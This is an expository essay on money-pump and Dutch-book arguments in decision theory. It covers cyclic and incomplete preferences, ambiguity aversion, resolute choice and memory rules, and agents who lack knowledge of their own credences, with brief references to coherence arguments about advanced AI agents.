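But she doesn't have to know that her preferences are inconsistent. In the upfront pump she uses three comparisons, C over A, B over C and A⁻ over B, and each settles one step of the calculation. She can take each step without considering the other two comparisons or noticing that her preferences form a cycle.

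If the thought did occur to her, it wouldn't change the result. Her preferences and her predictions about her later choices would be the same, so paying would still look better than refusing. The thought would help only if it led her to change her preferences or her way of choosing, for example by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and then keeping to it.

However, a mistake about her own preferences could save her from paying, because in this pump she pays when she predicts her future choices accurately. Suppose she wrongly believes that she would turn down C if the dean offered it. Then she expects to keep A by refusing everything, so she declines to pay the $20. She also declines B, but then unexpectedly wants C and takes it. She loses no money.

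### Is paying for nothing a different outcome?

The sophisticated candidate might try to escape by describing her options more precisely. She might say that she generally prefers A less $20 to B, but would rather have B when the $20 is a payment for something she could have kept, because paying in that case is worse than simply being $20 poorer. So she refuses the dean's first offer and accepts his second.

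Anyone could use this move to defend any choice. If outcomes count as different whenever their histories differ, no series of choices can violate a rule against cycles, because the agent never compares the same outcome twice. To avoid this, Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

Some finer descriptions pass this test. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy (2014) discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He would feel like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but not if the alternative was Rome. Maurice can reasonably care about cowardice, so staying at home like a coward and staying at home for comfort are different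 outcomes, and his apparent cycle disappears.

Gustafsson accepts this, but he thinks Maurice should care about the cowardice itself, not about which alternative was available. He also argues that rationality requires indifference between getting A⁻ and getting A⁻ when one could have kept A. This claim is easier to dispute. Many people hate being made fools of, and it isn't obvious that humiliation matters less than cowardice. Asking for less money wouldn't help the dean, because paying him one dollar for nothing might be just as humiliating as paying him twenty. If it is rational to mind the humiliation, and the candidate minds it enough, she is safe from this money pump.

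Another defence compares the candidate at different moments to different people. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Brian Hedden argues that agents caught in a money pump are in a similar position, since two rational players can produce a result that is bad for both. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the players want different things. The candidate has the same preferences at every offer and knows what she has already done, so she should have no trouble cooperating with herself.

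Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to the comparison. He imagines a couple who own things jointly. The wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, but her husband prefers Z to Y. A trader can sell Y to her in exchange for X, Z to him in exchange for Y, and X back to her in exchange for Z, charging a small fee each time. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences or has done anything irrational. Rabinowicz thinks a single person with poor control over her later choices may be in a similar position, which is one reason he denies that his own money pump proves cyclic preferences irrational.

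### Pumps that need no predictions

Dougherty avoids the argument about self-trust by making predictions unnecessary. His character Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She owns a pint of each. Mr Whippee announces that he will offer her a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate.

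If she accepts all three trades, she again has one pint of each flavor and less money, and she can see this in advance. But if she refuses only the first trade, she ends up with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate, no strawberry and all her money. Compared with accepting everything, she has a pint of vanilla and some money in place of a pint of strawberry, and she prefers the strawberry. She likewise prefers accepting the first trade under each of the four combinations of choices she might make about the later two. The other two trades work similarly, so she prefers the result of accepting each trade whatever she does about the others.

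So Jones doesn't have to trust herself, or even know what she will do next. A myopic Jones would lose in the same way. But this simpler argument covers fewer agents. The goods have to come in units, and her preference between one more pint of strawberry and one more pint of vanilla must not depend on how many pints she already has. Dougherty admits that his argument doesn't apply to someone whose cycle disappears when she owns two pints or more, although he thinks her preferences are irrational too. It also doesn't apply to a job candidate who can hold only one contract.

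Her choices must also not influence one another. If accepting the first trade would cause Jones to accept the others, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she is choosing between losing money and keeping everything, so she should refuse. Dougherty thinks it is enough to assume that her choices don't change her preferences and that she chooses only on the basis of them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because a choice now might make her less rational later. She might then turn down a trade just because she prefers to accept it.

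They also reject a pump by John Cantwell, in which the agent first picks one of three pairs (A⁻ or B, B⁻ or C, C⁻ or A) and then takes one option from it. In each pair she prefers the option with a payment, so she always pays for something she could have had for free by picking another pair. But if she started with A and ends up with C⁻, she prefers what she has now to what she had before, so it is hard to say that anyone has exploited her.

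The simplest version of the argument has no trader and no sequence of trades, so foresight doesn't help the agent. In 2013 Gustafsson argued, much as Davidson and colleagues had, that the real problem with cyclic preferences is that whichever of the three options the agent chooses, it prefers another.

Levy objects that the argument assumes someone's preferences between pairs of options settle her preferences when all three are available. Maurice, offered Rome, the Alps or staying at home, may happily go to Rome. Levy thinks the same can be true of someone whose preferences remain cyclic even when the options are described more finely. She may prefer C to A when those are the only options, but not when B is also available. So if she has to choose among all three, she won't necessarily be dissatisfied with her choice.

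Levy concludes that money pumps fail both with and without a sequence of trades, but his objection works better against the single choice than against the sequence. Rabinowicz points out that the persistent trader in his own example gives the agent only two options at a time, so it doesn't matter whether she could have chosen contentedly from the full set. The same is true of the upfront pump. The candidate may have a good answer about which of the three contracts she would pick, but the dean never asks her to choose among all three.

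### Beyond cycles

Similar money pumps threaten some agents without cyclic preferences, such as those that can't compare some of their options. Suppose someone has no preference between an apple and an orange but isn't exactly indifferent either, so she would still have no preference if the apple cost her a penny. She starts with the apple. A trader offers her the orange for it, then offers the apple back for the orange and a penny. Her preferences allow both trades, so she may end up with her apple and a penny less. But they don't require her to accept the second trade, and if she refuses, the trader has only swapped an orange for an apple. Gustafsson considers this a poor exploitation scheme for that reason.

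Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, find a pump that does compel the agent to pay. The agent cares whether the evidence about a bet is clear or ambiguous. Imagine two urns of red and black balls. She knows that half the balls in the known urn are red, but she doesn't know the proportion in the mystery urn. Many people would rather bet on the known urn than on the mystery urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single credence explains both preferences, because the credence in red from the mystery urn would have to be below 0.5 to explain the preference about red and above 0.5 to explain the preference about black.

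Elga and Gustafsson first show that such a person can foresee a reversal in her own preferences. Suppose someone draws a ball from each urn and will tell her only whether the colours match. If they match, a ticket on red from the known urn wins exactly when a ticket on red from the mystery urn does, so she will be indifferent between them, and likewise for the two tickets on black. If the colours differ, red from the known urn wins exactly when black from the mystery urn does, and black from the known urn wins exactly when red from the mystery urn does. She will be indifferent within each of these pairs, so she can't strictly prefer the known urn for both colours. Therefore, for at least one colour, she prefers the known urn now but knows that after either announcement she will find the mystery urn at least as good.

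Say the colour is red. She holds a ticket on red from the known urn, and the ticket carries a small fee. The trader offers to let her keep it for a slightly larger fee and make no more offers. If she refuses, she will hear the announcement, and he will then offer to swap her ticket for one on red from the mystery urn with no fee. She knows she would accept whatever the announcement was, since the new ticket would by then be at least as good as hers and would be free. But for now she prefers the known urn, even with the larger fee. So she pays the larger fee, although she could have kept her ticket on the original terms by refusing both offers.

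As in the upfront pump, every recommended move ends the trading, so she needs to trust herself only as long as she has made no mistake. A myopic or naive bettor would refuse the larger fee, so Elga and Gustafsson construct a different series of trades for those agents. The bettor starts with a ticket on the mystery urn that comes with a small bonus, trades it for one on the known urn before the announcement, and afterwards trades back to a mystery ticket without the bonus. A sophisticated bettor would foresee the second trade and keep her original ticket. As with the dean's contracts, exploiting the two kinds of agent takes different series of trades. An earlier paper by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein had shown only how to exploit naive bettors, and it suggested that sophisticated choice would protect the others.

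The result also assumes that once the bettor has learned something, she ignores what her tickets would have paid in the cases it rules out. She must also be willing to pay a little to avoid ambiguity, so the pump doesn't work on anyone who uses ambiguity only to break exact ties. Elga and Gustafsson conclude only that caring about ambiguity is irrational if vulnerability to money pumps is a mark of irrationality. They acknowledge that establishing this condition would take more argument, including a proof that suitable preferences that don't take ambiguity into account are safe from money pumps.

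They also assume that the bettor's preferences are transitive and complete at every moment, so she would find no cycle however closely she examined them before the announcement. She pays because she has correctly predicted that she will soon want a different ticket.

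## Can an agent that knows it is inconsistent avoid loss by changing how it chooses?

Suppose the job candidate discovers that her preferences form a cycle. In the upfront pump, the dean asks for $20 to let her keep contract A without further offers. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A and then C for A. Knowing about the cycle gives her a reason to stop following her preferences one step at a time.

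She could make a plan and keep to it, refuse anything worse than what she has already turned down, charge herself a fee for swapping contracts, or refuse to swap them at all. Any of these can let her leave the office with contract A and her $20. They require different knowledge and have different drawbacks, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent could follow them.

### Keeping to a plan

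An agent is resolute if it adopts a plan and keeps to it even when its preferences at a later step favour departing. Edward McClennen defended this way of choosing as better than backward induction. As Rabinowicz describes it, a resolute agent considers every outcome it could reach, picks one that is worth choosing, and then makes each move that leads there. The candidate has no reason to aim for A⁻ (contract A less $20), because she could aim for A instead. She could reasonably aim for any of the three contracts, but each plan requires her to go against her preferences once:

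- To keep A, she must turn down C at the last offer, although she prefers C to A.
- To get C, she must turn down B, although she prefers B to the C she would get by refusing.
- To get B, she must refuse to pay the $20, although she prefers A⁻ to the B she would get by refusing.

She also needs a way to choose which option to aim for. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if at least one of its options is worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious if none is. A resolute agent with a vicious cycle has no plan worth adopting. McClennen avoids this problem by assuming that some available option is always worth choosing.

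Choosing a whole plan can be computationally hard, because the agent can no longer solve a long problem by working backwards through small ones. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) treats resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's successive selves, and proposes versions that prevent money pumps and remain practical to compute for agents that depart from expected utility theory.

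### Why turn down C?

Suppose the candidate plans to keep A and has refused the dean's first two offers. The dean now makes his last offer, C, which she prefers to A. Gustafsson asks why she would say no. He finds six accounts of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all as answers to money pumps.

On one account, she acts against her preference. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because her preferences are supposed to reflect everything she cares about. A defender might answer that the plan kept her from paying the $20. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but is no reason to keep to it now that her alternative to A is C rather than A⁻.

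According to Rabinowicz, McClennen's own answer is that committing to a plan changes how the agent evaluates her options, so that by the time the dean offers C, she regards A as the better choice. Gustafsson counts this as a win for the money-pump argument. He also objects that if she can change her preferences at the start, the original problem left out that option, and a trader could make it too costly to be worth taking. He makes the same point about plans that supposedly leave her unable to accept C, and he doubts that plans can do this. Rabinowicz disagrees that planning changes the problem, because a resolute agent still has to decide at every step whether to follow the plan.

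If she also cares about keeping to her plans, or about not being a money pump, she might prefer overall to turn down C. Gustafsson considers both preferences irrational. Having made a plan earlier does not in itself give her a reason to follow it. And once she has refused to pay the $20, the dean can no longer pump her, so a dislike of being pumped can't explain turning down C.

These objections rely on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on options that are no longer available.

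The blog essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this principle because agents that follow it do badly in some decision problems. A standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they arrive. Once in town, he gains nothing by paying, so if he considers only what he can still affect, he won't pay. The driver predicts this and leaves him behind. The candidate's problem is similar, except that she makes the prediction herself. She pays the dean because she expects to give in later.

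Gustafsson could accept that the man would be better off as someone who pays, and still deny that paying is rational once he reaches town. The disagreement is therefore about whether to judge single choices or the whole policy that produces them, and the money pump alone doesn't settle it.

Rabinowicz takes a middle position, treating resoluteness as a form of self-control that is good to have but that rationality doesn't require. In his proposal, wise choice, an agent considers only the plans it expects to carry out. The candidate should refuse to pay if she knows she can hold out against C. If she knows she would give in, she should work backwards from that prediction, and paying may be her best option. Two people with the same cyclic preferences could therefore act differently and both be rational.

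This makes knowledge of her own self-control important. If she overestimates it and gives in when the dean offers B, she ends up with a contract she likes less than A⁻. If she holds out until he offers C and only then gives in, she gets C for free.

### Remembering what she has refused

Another defence is never to choose an option after turning down something she prefers to it. In the upfront pump, once she has refused to pay $20 for A, she can't take B, because she has turned down A⁻, which she prefers to B. After she has turned down B, she can't take C, because she prefers B to C. So she keeps A. If she knows that she follows this rule, then when the dean first asks for money, she can foresee that she will keep A without paying, so she refuses.

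The rule also helps an agent who can't foresee the offers. If the dean makes the standard pump's offers one at a time, without warning, she gives up A for C but then refuses B, because she remembers giving up A, which she prefers to B. She pays for at most one swap and gets a contract she prefers to A.

But with cyclic preferences the rule makes her act against a preference, since she has to turn down C in favour of A. It can also leave her with no permitted choice. Suppose that after she refuses C, the dean unexpectedly offers her B for A again. The rule bars B because she turned down A⁻, and it bars keeping A because she turned down C.

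### Agents that can't compare some options

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that a memory rule works better for agents whose preferences are incomplete, meaning they can't compare some of their options.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Robert Aumann and Truman Bewley among those who deny that rationality requires complete preferences. If they are right, an agent can be rational without maximising expected utility in the usual sense, because no agent with incomplete preferences does so. Gustafsson also relies on completeness in his arguments for transitivity, continuity and the stronger forms of independence.

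The simple pump with the apple and the orange doesn't force anyone to pay, so Gustafsson constructs one that is meant to. A woman has an apple, has no preference between it and an orange, and would still have none if either cost her a penny or two. A trader tells her that he will make up to four offers and stop as soon as she accepts one:

1. She keeps the apple and pays one cent.
2. She keeps the apple and pays two cents.
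3. She swaps the apple for the orange.
4. She swaps the apple for the orange and pays one cent.

Her preferences allow her to accept the last offer or refuse it, so if she refuses the free orange, she risks paying a cent for it, with no chance of getting anything she prefers to a free orange. Gustafsson argues that she should accept the free orange as a precaution. So when the trader asks for two cents, she is choosing between the apple less two cents and the orange, and her preferences allow either. If she refuses to pay one cent, she therefore risks paying two, again with no chance of getting something she prefers. So she pays one cent for an apple she could have kept for free.

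The memory rule protects her because it stops her from paying a cent for the orange after refusing it for free, or two cents for the apple after refusing to pay one. When the trader makes his first offer, she knows that refusing will leave her with the apple or the orange and all her money.

Unlike the job candidate, she never has to choose against a preference. Thornley's proof of this assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows the offers, and that she can reason backwards from later choices. Suppose the rule bars her from taking Y because she turned down X, which she prefers to Y. This forces her to act against a preference only if she likes her remaining option, Z, less than Y. By transitivity, she then also likes Z less than X. Turning down X could therefore only lead to something worse, and she would have foreseen this and taken X.

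The proof relies on transitivity, so it fails for cyclic preferences. When the dean offers the candidate C for A, the rule bars her from accepting because she turned down B. She doesn't prefer B to A, so it made sense to turn down B in the hope of keeping A. But she does prefer C to A, and she now has to refuse C.

Gustafsson had already considered a rule like Thornley's, which he calls the Conservative Approach. An agent following it keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He grants that such an agent never acts against its preferences, but he sees nothing irrational in departing from the plan when the agent has no preference either way. Replying to Thornley, Gustafsson said that even if the woman remembers refusing the free orange, that gives her no reason to refuse the orange for a cent when she doesn't prefer the apple. He added that completing her preferences would protect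 her too, so wanting to avoid pumps isn't by itself a reason to favour the memory rule.

These replies show at most that rationality doesn't require the memory rule. Thornley needs only the weaker claim that an agent can follow the rule without acting against its preferences, because he is asking whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, not whether they should.

Gustafsson's argument is weaker against an agent that is certain it will follow the rule. He holds that even an agent that knows how it will break a tie must take the precaution of paying one cent at the first offer. He reasons that refusing would have been irrational if the agent had gone on to pay two cents, and that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent in fact does later. But he accepts that it can depend on what the agent expects to do. An agent that is sure it won't pay two cents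 has little reason to pay one cent to avoid doing so.

Some readers of Thornley's argument replied that the rule might gradually complete an agent's preferences. Every refusal restricts what the agent can do later, so after enough of them it might behave as if it could compare everything. But the rule allows behaviour that complete preferences don't. The woman may swap her apple for an orange, swap it back, and then refuse to give up the apple for an orange and a cent. If her preferences were complete, making both free swaps would show that she was indifferent between the fruits, so she would have to prefer the orange and a cent to the apple.

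### Charging herself a fee

The candidate could also act as though every swap among the three contracts cost her an extra fee. Suppose she sets this fee at $400 and would give up at most $300 to have C rather than A. She then turns down C when she has A. Since she can count on keeping A, she also turns down B and refuses to pay the dean.

A $100 fee would not help. She would still take C for A, so when the dean offers B, she faces a swap whether she accepts or refuses. The fee applies either way and cancels out, and she would take B. But paying the dean $20 involves no swap and avoids the fee, so the fee makes paying him look even better.

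If she starts with B, the last offer in the upfront pump is A, and if she starts with C, it is B. To protect her whichever contract she starts with, a fee must therefore exceed what she would give up to get A instead of B, B instead of C, and C instead of A. With a fee that high, she never swaps one of the contracts for another. A lower fee can protect a myopic agent in the standard pump. The dean has to lead her all the way round the cycle, so the fee only has to exceed what she would give up for the weakest of her three preferences.

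The fee is imaginary, since she pays it to herself. She has to keep treating it as real while the dean offers her C, and that takes the same self-control as keeping to a plan.

### Refusing to trade

If she never swaps these contracts and never pays to keep one, the dean can't take anything from her, whatever he has planned. To follow this rule, she needs to know only which options are in her cycle. But she also turns down C when he offers it for free and has no other offers to make, and if she starts with B, she never gets A. Someone who rarely meets a trader like the dean might lose more by refusing good trades than by being pumped once.

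It also isn't always obvious what counts as refusing. *On Money-Pump Arguments* points out that turning a diagram of a money pump upside down gives a formally equivalent problem with a different interpretation. The same diagram could describe a candidate who keeps contract A unless she signs for C, or one who gets C unless she signs for A. A policy of doing nothing would leave her with A in the first case and C in the second.

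She might try a narrower policy of refusing only trades that would leave her paying for something she could have kept. In the upfront pump, she would then refuse to pay the $20 but go on to take B. She would avoid the pump, but she likes B less than A⁻, which she would have had if she had paid.

Gustafsson considers a related policy, self-regulation, under which an agent avoids, where possible, any move that might lead to an outcome she wouldn't pick if she could choose directly among all the possible outcomes. He constructs another pump against it. Suppose the candidate has a ticket that gives her a 1/3 chance of each contract. The dean asks for $20 to leave her alone. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer, for $40, to swap the contract she gets for the one she prefers to it. She would accept in every case, so refusing would leave her with a 1/3 chance of each contract,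 but $40 poorer. Paying now gives her the same chances for $20. She wouldn't pick either outcome if she could keep the ticket for free, so self-regulation doesn't rule out paying, and she pays the $20 to avoid losing $40.

The memory rule doesn't clearly help here. She turned down the ticket less $20, and her preferences among the contracts don't determine whether she likes C less $40 better or worse than that. She can still keep her money by resolving to refuse the swap, or by refusing all swaps.

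### A single offer

Suppose the dean announces no plan and simply offers C for A and $20. The table compares the four main defences.

| Defence | What she must know | What she gives up | What she does when offered C for A and $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a plan | The offers, and that she will keep to the plan | An option she prefers at some step | Accepts, since she has no plan for it |
| Memory rule | Her preferences and what she has turned down | An option she prefers, if her preferences are cyclic | Accepts, since she has turned nothing down |
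| Internal fee | Which contracts form the cycle and how strong each preference is | Any swap worth less than the fee | Refuses, if the fee is high enough |
| No swaps | Which contracts form the cycle | Every swap among them | Refuses |

Accepting this offer isn't a loss in itself, because she would rather pay $20 and have C than have A. The fee and the ban on swaps protect her against later offers that may never come, but they also keep her from getting a contract she wants.

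None of the defences helps if she has no contract yet and the dean offers her all three at once, because she has nothing to swap, no earlier choices to remember and no later ones to plan for.

### Does she still have the preferences she overrides?

If the candidate never takes C when she has A, it seems odd to say that she prefers C to A. Perhaps these defences remove an agent's cyclic preferences rather than protect an agent that has them.

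The answer depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preference with choice, an approach that *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) credits to Paul Samuelson and John Hicks. On this approach, an observer can attribute preferences to an agent without making any claim about what the agent feels.

Gustafsson defines a preference as a disposition to rank options in one's mind. Someone prefers C to A if she would rank C higher when comparing them, even if she hasn't compared them yet. On this definition, she could rank C above A every time and never act on it. Rabinowicz treats a preference as a judgment about which of two options would be worth choosing if they were the only ones available, and he allows that an agent may not always act on that judgment.

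The objection is weak against the plan and the memory rule, whichever definition we use. A candidate who uses either still takes C over A when she expects no other offers and has turned nothing down. She refuses C only as part of a series. Even an observer who looks only at her choices could find the cycle by offering her each pair separately. No assignment of utilities to the three contracts fits all her choices, because C would need a higher utility than A in a single offer and a lower one in a series.

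The objection is stronger against an agent that refuses every swap. If preference is choice, such an agent seems to prefer whatever it already has. But an observer could also look at its choices between lotteries. Suppose the candidate always refuses to swap A for C, but before she has any contract, she would pay to raise her chance of getting C instead of A. This suggests that she still prefers C, and that a trader might be able to use lotteries to build a money pump.

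An observer can also be wrong about what an agent is choosing between. *On Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who pays again and again to move between cities. Her preferences seem cyclic if she cares about which city she is in, but not if she wants the travel itself.

Neither definition of preference fully supports Gustafsson's argument. If an agent prefers whatever it chooses, it can't choose against its preferences, so he can't object that resolute agents do. He could still say that an agent that has stopped choosing in a cycle has given up its cyclic preferences. If preference is an internal ranking, his objection makes sense, but an agent can have a cyclic ranking and lose nothing. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* would then seem to be right that the loss may reflect a fault in how an agent acts on its attitudes rather than in the attitudes themselves.

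The definitions also matter for incomplete preferences. Some defend completeness on the grounds that people do eventually choose. *Constructive Decision Theory* argues that this defense may suit a theory of consistent choice, but that a theory of people's tastes has to allow for indecision. It adds that a comparison can remain unresolved because the options are obscure or would take too long to compare. On Gustafsson's definition, unresolved comparisons aren't necessarily gaps in someone's preferences, because she might rank the options if she did compare them.

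### Why become more coherent?

The candidate could change her preferences instead of working around them. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has asked why an agent in this position should become more coherent rather than less.

Grace questions whether losing money gives the agent a reason to change how it chooses. In the standard pump, the agent gets from A to A⁻ through swaps that each look like an improvement. A⁻ is worse than A when the two are compared directly, but the series of swaps suggests that it is better. Grace asks why the agent should trust the direct comparison and ignore the series.

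In Grace's example, an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It would trade an apple for $2 and then the $2 for two apples, so it is implicitly indifferent between one apple and two. By repeating these trades, it can reach any number of apples. If it also values a loaf of bread at $2, the bread is worth both one apple and two apples to it, so the inconsistency spreads to bread. Eventually it can value almost anything at almost any amount, and it can judge either more or less coherence to be an improvement. Grace isn't sure that every inconsistency spreads this far. She also notes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and that people seem to become more coherent over time.

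AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes inconsistent valuation as wasteful. A company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities might try to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next. A creature that always values red balls 12 times as much as blue balls is much like one that values them inconsistently, but it wastes a little less.

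This suggests an answer to Grace for some agents. The three executives disagree about textiles, but all of them would presumably agree that starting an expansion and then scrapping it wasted money. An agent that values an apple at $1 on some days and $2 on others can still prefer two apples to one every day, and so always regard ending up with fewer apples and no more money as a loss. Similarly, whichever of her three preferences the candidate gives up, she still prefers A to A⁻. This gives her a reason to break the cycle, though it doesn't tell her which preference to drop. The answer doesn't work for an agent that accepts every consequence of its valuations at once, because that agent is indifferent between one apple and two and so doesn't regard losing an apple as a loss.

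Outside pressure might push agents towards coherence even if they had no reason of their own to change. *Agency and Coherence* argues that an incoherent agent on its own falls into traps only when they happen to come up, whereas coherent agents would seek it out and exploit it. Over time, this could make incoherent agents rarer. But this pressure affects only agents that can be exploited, and exploiters would gain nothing from a candidate who refuses every swap, even if she still ranks the three contracts in a circle.

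## What if the agent does not know its own beliefs, or does not reliably act on them?

The job candidate always knew which of two contracts she preferred, and she chose that one unless she had adopted a rule against it. Real agents can be wrong about their own attitudes, and they can fail to act on the ones they know they have. *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* (Roush 2016) gives the example of people who sincerely deny any racial bias but who, in experiments, favour some résumés over others that differ only in the race the name suggests. And someone who knows exactly how confident she is may still turn down a bet she considers good because she is tired or distracted.

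Philosophers have studied these failures mostly in connection with credences. Zollman and Dorst's main example is an agent who can predict that her own opinion will drift.

### An agent who learns only from heads

Reflection, the principle that Christensen attacked with the example of the drug LSQ, requires today's credence to equal the probability-weighted average of the credences one might have later. Suppose a patient thinks a test is equally likely to come back positive or negative. She will be 60% confident that she is ill after a positive result and 20% confident after a negative one. According to Reflection, her credence today that she is ill should be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

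In the coin example, an agent's credence today that a fair coin will land heads is 0.5. If it lands heads, she will find out and become certain of it. If it lands tails, she will learn nothing and her credence will stay at 0.5. Her expected credence in heads tomorrow is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This differs from her credence today, so she violates Reflection.

If she is still unsure tomorrow, it seems she could simply infer that the coin landed tails, because heads would have made her certain. Zollman and Dorst describe two agents who don't draw this inference, for different reasons.

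The unstable agent always knows her own credences. Today she rules out the possibility that the coin lands heads without her becoming certain that it did. If it lands tails, she knows that she is unsure, so she can stay 50% confident of heads only by giving credence to the possibility she had ruled out, and she has no evidence for it.

The non-introspective agent never changes her mind about how the coin will affect her, but she doesn't always know her own credences. After the coin lands tails, her credence in heads is 0.5, but she doesn't know that it is. She is 50% confident that the coin landed tails, and 50% confident that it landed heads and she is certain it did. This combination sounds odd, but her credences obey the laws of probability at every moment, as do the unstable agent's. A bookmaker can exploit either agent only by betting both before and after the toss.

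### Posted prices

Suppose the agent posts a price each day for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. The price always equals her credence, and the bookmaker may buy or sell at that price. Today he buys one ticket from her for $0.50. If tomorrow's price is $1, he will do nothing. If it is still $0.50, he will sell her two tickets for a total of $1.

If the coin lands heads, she has collected $0.50 and owes him $1. If it lands tails, she owes him nothing, but she has collected $0.50 and spent $1 on two worthless tickets. She loses $0.50 either way.

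The bookmaker infers how the coin landed from the agent's price, without looking at the coin. The non-introspective agent can see that price too, so she can avoid being exploited. If she notices that she is about to post $0.50 again, she can infer that the coin landed tails and post a price of zero instead. She then keeps the $0.50 after tails and loses $0.50 after heads, which is a fair bet. Looking at her price does not help the unstable agent, because she already knew her credence and did not conclude from it that the coin landed tails.

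The non-introspective agent has learned a fact about herself that bears on the coin, so she isn't just adjusting her prices to avoid a Dutch book. A bettor with credence 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails could do that by dividing each number by their sum and posting $0.50 for each ticket. If she did this only when a bookmaker was around, she would be hiding her inconsistency without fixing it. If she did it whenever she acted, Zollman and Dorst argue, her real credence would be 0.5 and the 0.75s would be just numbers she used to calculate it.

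Still, her escape does little to defend violations of Reflection, because the credences she acts on satisfy it. Once she has corrected herself, she is certain of heads after heads and certain of tails after tails. Her credence in heads will therefore be either 1 or 0, and the average of the two is 0.5, her credence today.

### A test bet

An agent who has to post prices can hardly avoid learning what those prices are, so this set-up may be unfair to someone who lacks self-knowledge. In a more common version, the bookmaker names the price and the agent accepts any bet that is at least fair by her credences, which she might do without knowing what those credences are.

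The bookmaker can still discover the agent's beliefs by offering her trades. Today he buys ten tickets from her for $5, each paying $1 if the coin lands heads. Tomorrow he offers to sell one back for $0.99. If she is certain of heads, she buys it, and he stops there. If she refuses, he offers her twenty tickets for $10, which is a fair price for someone who is 50% confident of heads.

| | After heads | After tails |
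|---|---|---|
| Ten tickets sold today | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| One ticket at $0.99 | −$0.99 | Refuses |
| Twenty tickets at $10 | No offer | −$10.00 |
| Payment on the tickets he still holds | −$9.00 | $0 |
| **Total** | **−$4.99** | **−$5.00** |

The non-introspective agent can again avoid the loss by learning from what she does. She would have bought the single ticket if she had been certain of heads, so she can infer from her refusal that the coin landed tails. She then turns down the twenty tickets and keeps her $5. It is reasonable to expect this inference of her, because the bookmaker's plan relies on the same information. He is guaranteed a profit only if he knows beforehand that she will refuse the single ticket exactly when the coin lands tails, and a fair bookmaker isn't allowed to know this unless she can know it too.

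### Bets fixed in advance

Now suppose the bookmaker must decide today which bets he will offer on both days, and can't adjust them to her prices or her answers. He can still exploit the unstable agent:

| | Heads, and she becomes certain | Heads, but she stays unsure | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet offered today | −$1 | −$100 | +$2 |
| Bet offered tomorrow | $0 | +$7 | −$3 |
| **Total** | **−$1** | **−$93** | **−$1** |

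Today she divides her credence equally between the outer columns and gives none to the middle one, so the first bet is worth 0.5 × (−$1) + 0.5 × $2 = $0.50 to her. If she is unsure tomorrow, she will divide her credence equally between the middle column and tails, so the second bet will be worth 0.5 × $7 + 0.5 × (−$3) = $2 to her. If she is certain of heads, the second bet will be worth $0 to her. She accepts both bets and loses at least $1 whatever happens.

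No plan of this kind works against the non-introspective agent, even if she learns nothing from her own actions. Any bet gives her *h* dollars after heads and *t* dollars after tails, where either may be negative. When her credence in heads is 0.5, she accepts only if *h* + *t* is at least zero. When she is certain of heads, she accepts only if *h* is at least zero.

Today her credence is 0.5, so for any bet she accepts, *h* + *t* is at least zero. Tomorrow there are three ways she might accept a bet:

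- If she would accept it both after heads and after tails, *h* + *t* is at least zero.
- If she would accept it only after heads, her gain there is *h*, which is at least zero, and after tails she gains nothing.
- If she would accept it only after tails, *h* is negative and *h* + *t* is at least zero. Her gain after tails is therefore positive, and after heads she loses nothing.

So for every bet, her result after heads and her result after tails add up to zero or more. The same is true of all the bets together, which means she can't lose money in both cases.

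This is because tomorrow she will either have today's credences or be certain of the truth, so she can never expect to do worse by leaving a decision until then. Zollman and Dorst say that such an agent "values" her future credences, and they point out that she can do so while violating Reflection only because she lacks self-knowledge. For an agent who always knows her own credences, valuing her future credences and satisfying Reflection are equivalent.

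### Why the ignorance does not last

Zollman and Dorst's main result is that if the agent and the bookmaker both know that she always acts on her credences, then any choice that depends on those credences reveals them. Such an agent may not know her credences at first, but she can learn them by acting.

An agent cannot always learn her beliefs from her choices. Suppose someone offers her a bet tomorrow that pays $2 if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. She would accept at a credence of 0.5 and also if she were certain of heads, so she cannot tell from accepting which credence she has. If the coin landed tails, she loses a dollar that a more self-aware agent would have kept. But she can find out her credence whenever she likes. For example, she could promise herself a reward under a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best average result when they state their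 true credence, and then see what she is inclined to state.

The same assumption explains why it sounds absurd to say "It's 40% likely, but I have no idea how likely I think it is." We take the first half of the sentence to reliably express the speaker's credence. If she made it clear that she was guessing at her own credence, and that it might really be 30% or 50%, the sentence would not sound odd.

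Self-knowledge protects an agent only if she uses it. The unstable agent has perfect self-knowledge, but she still loses in all three set-ups because she never considers what she could learn about the coin from her uncertainty.

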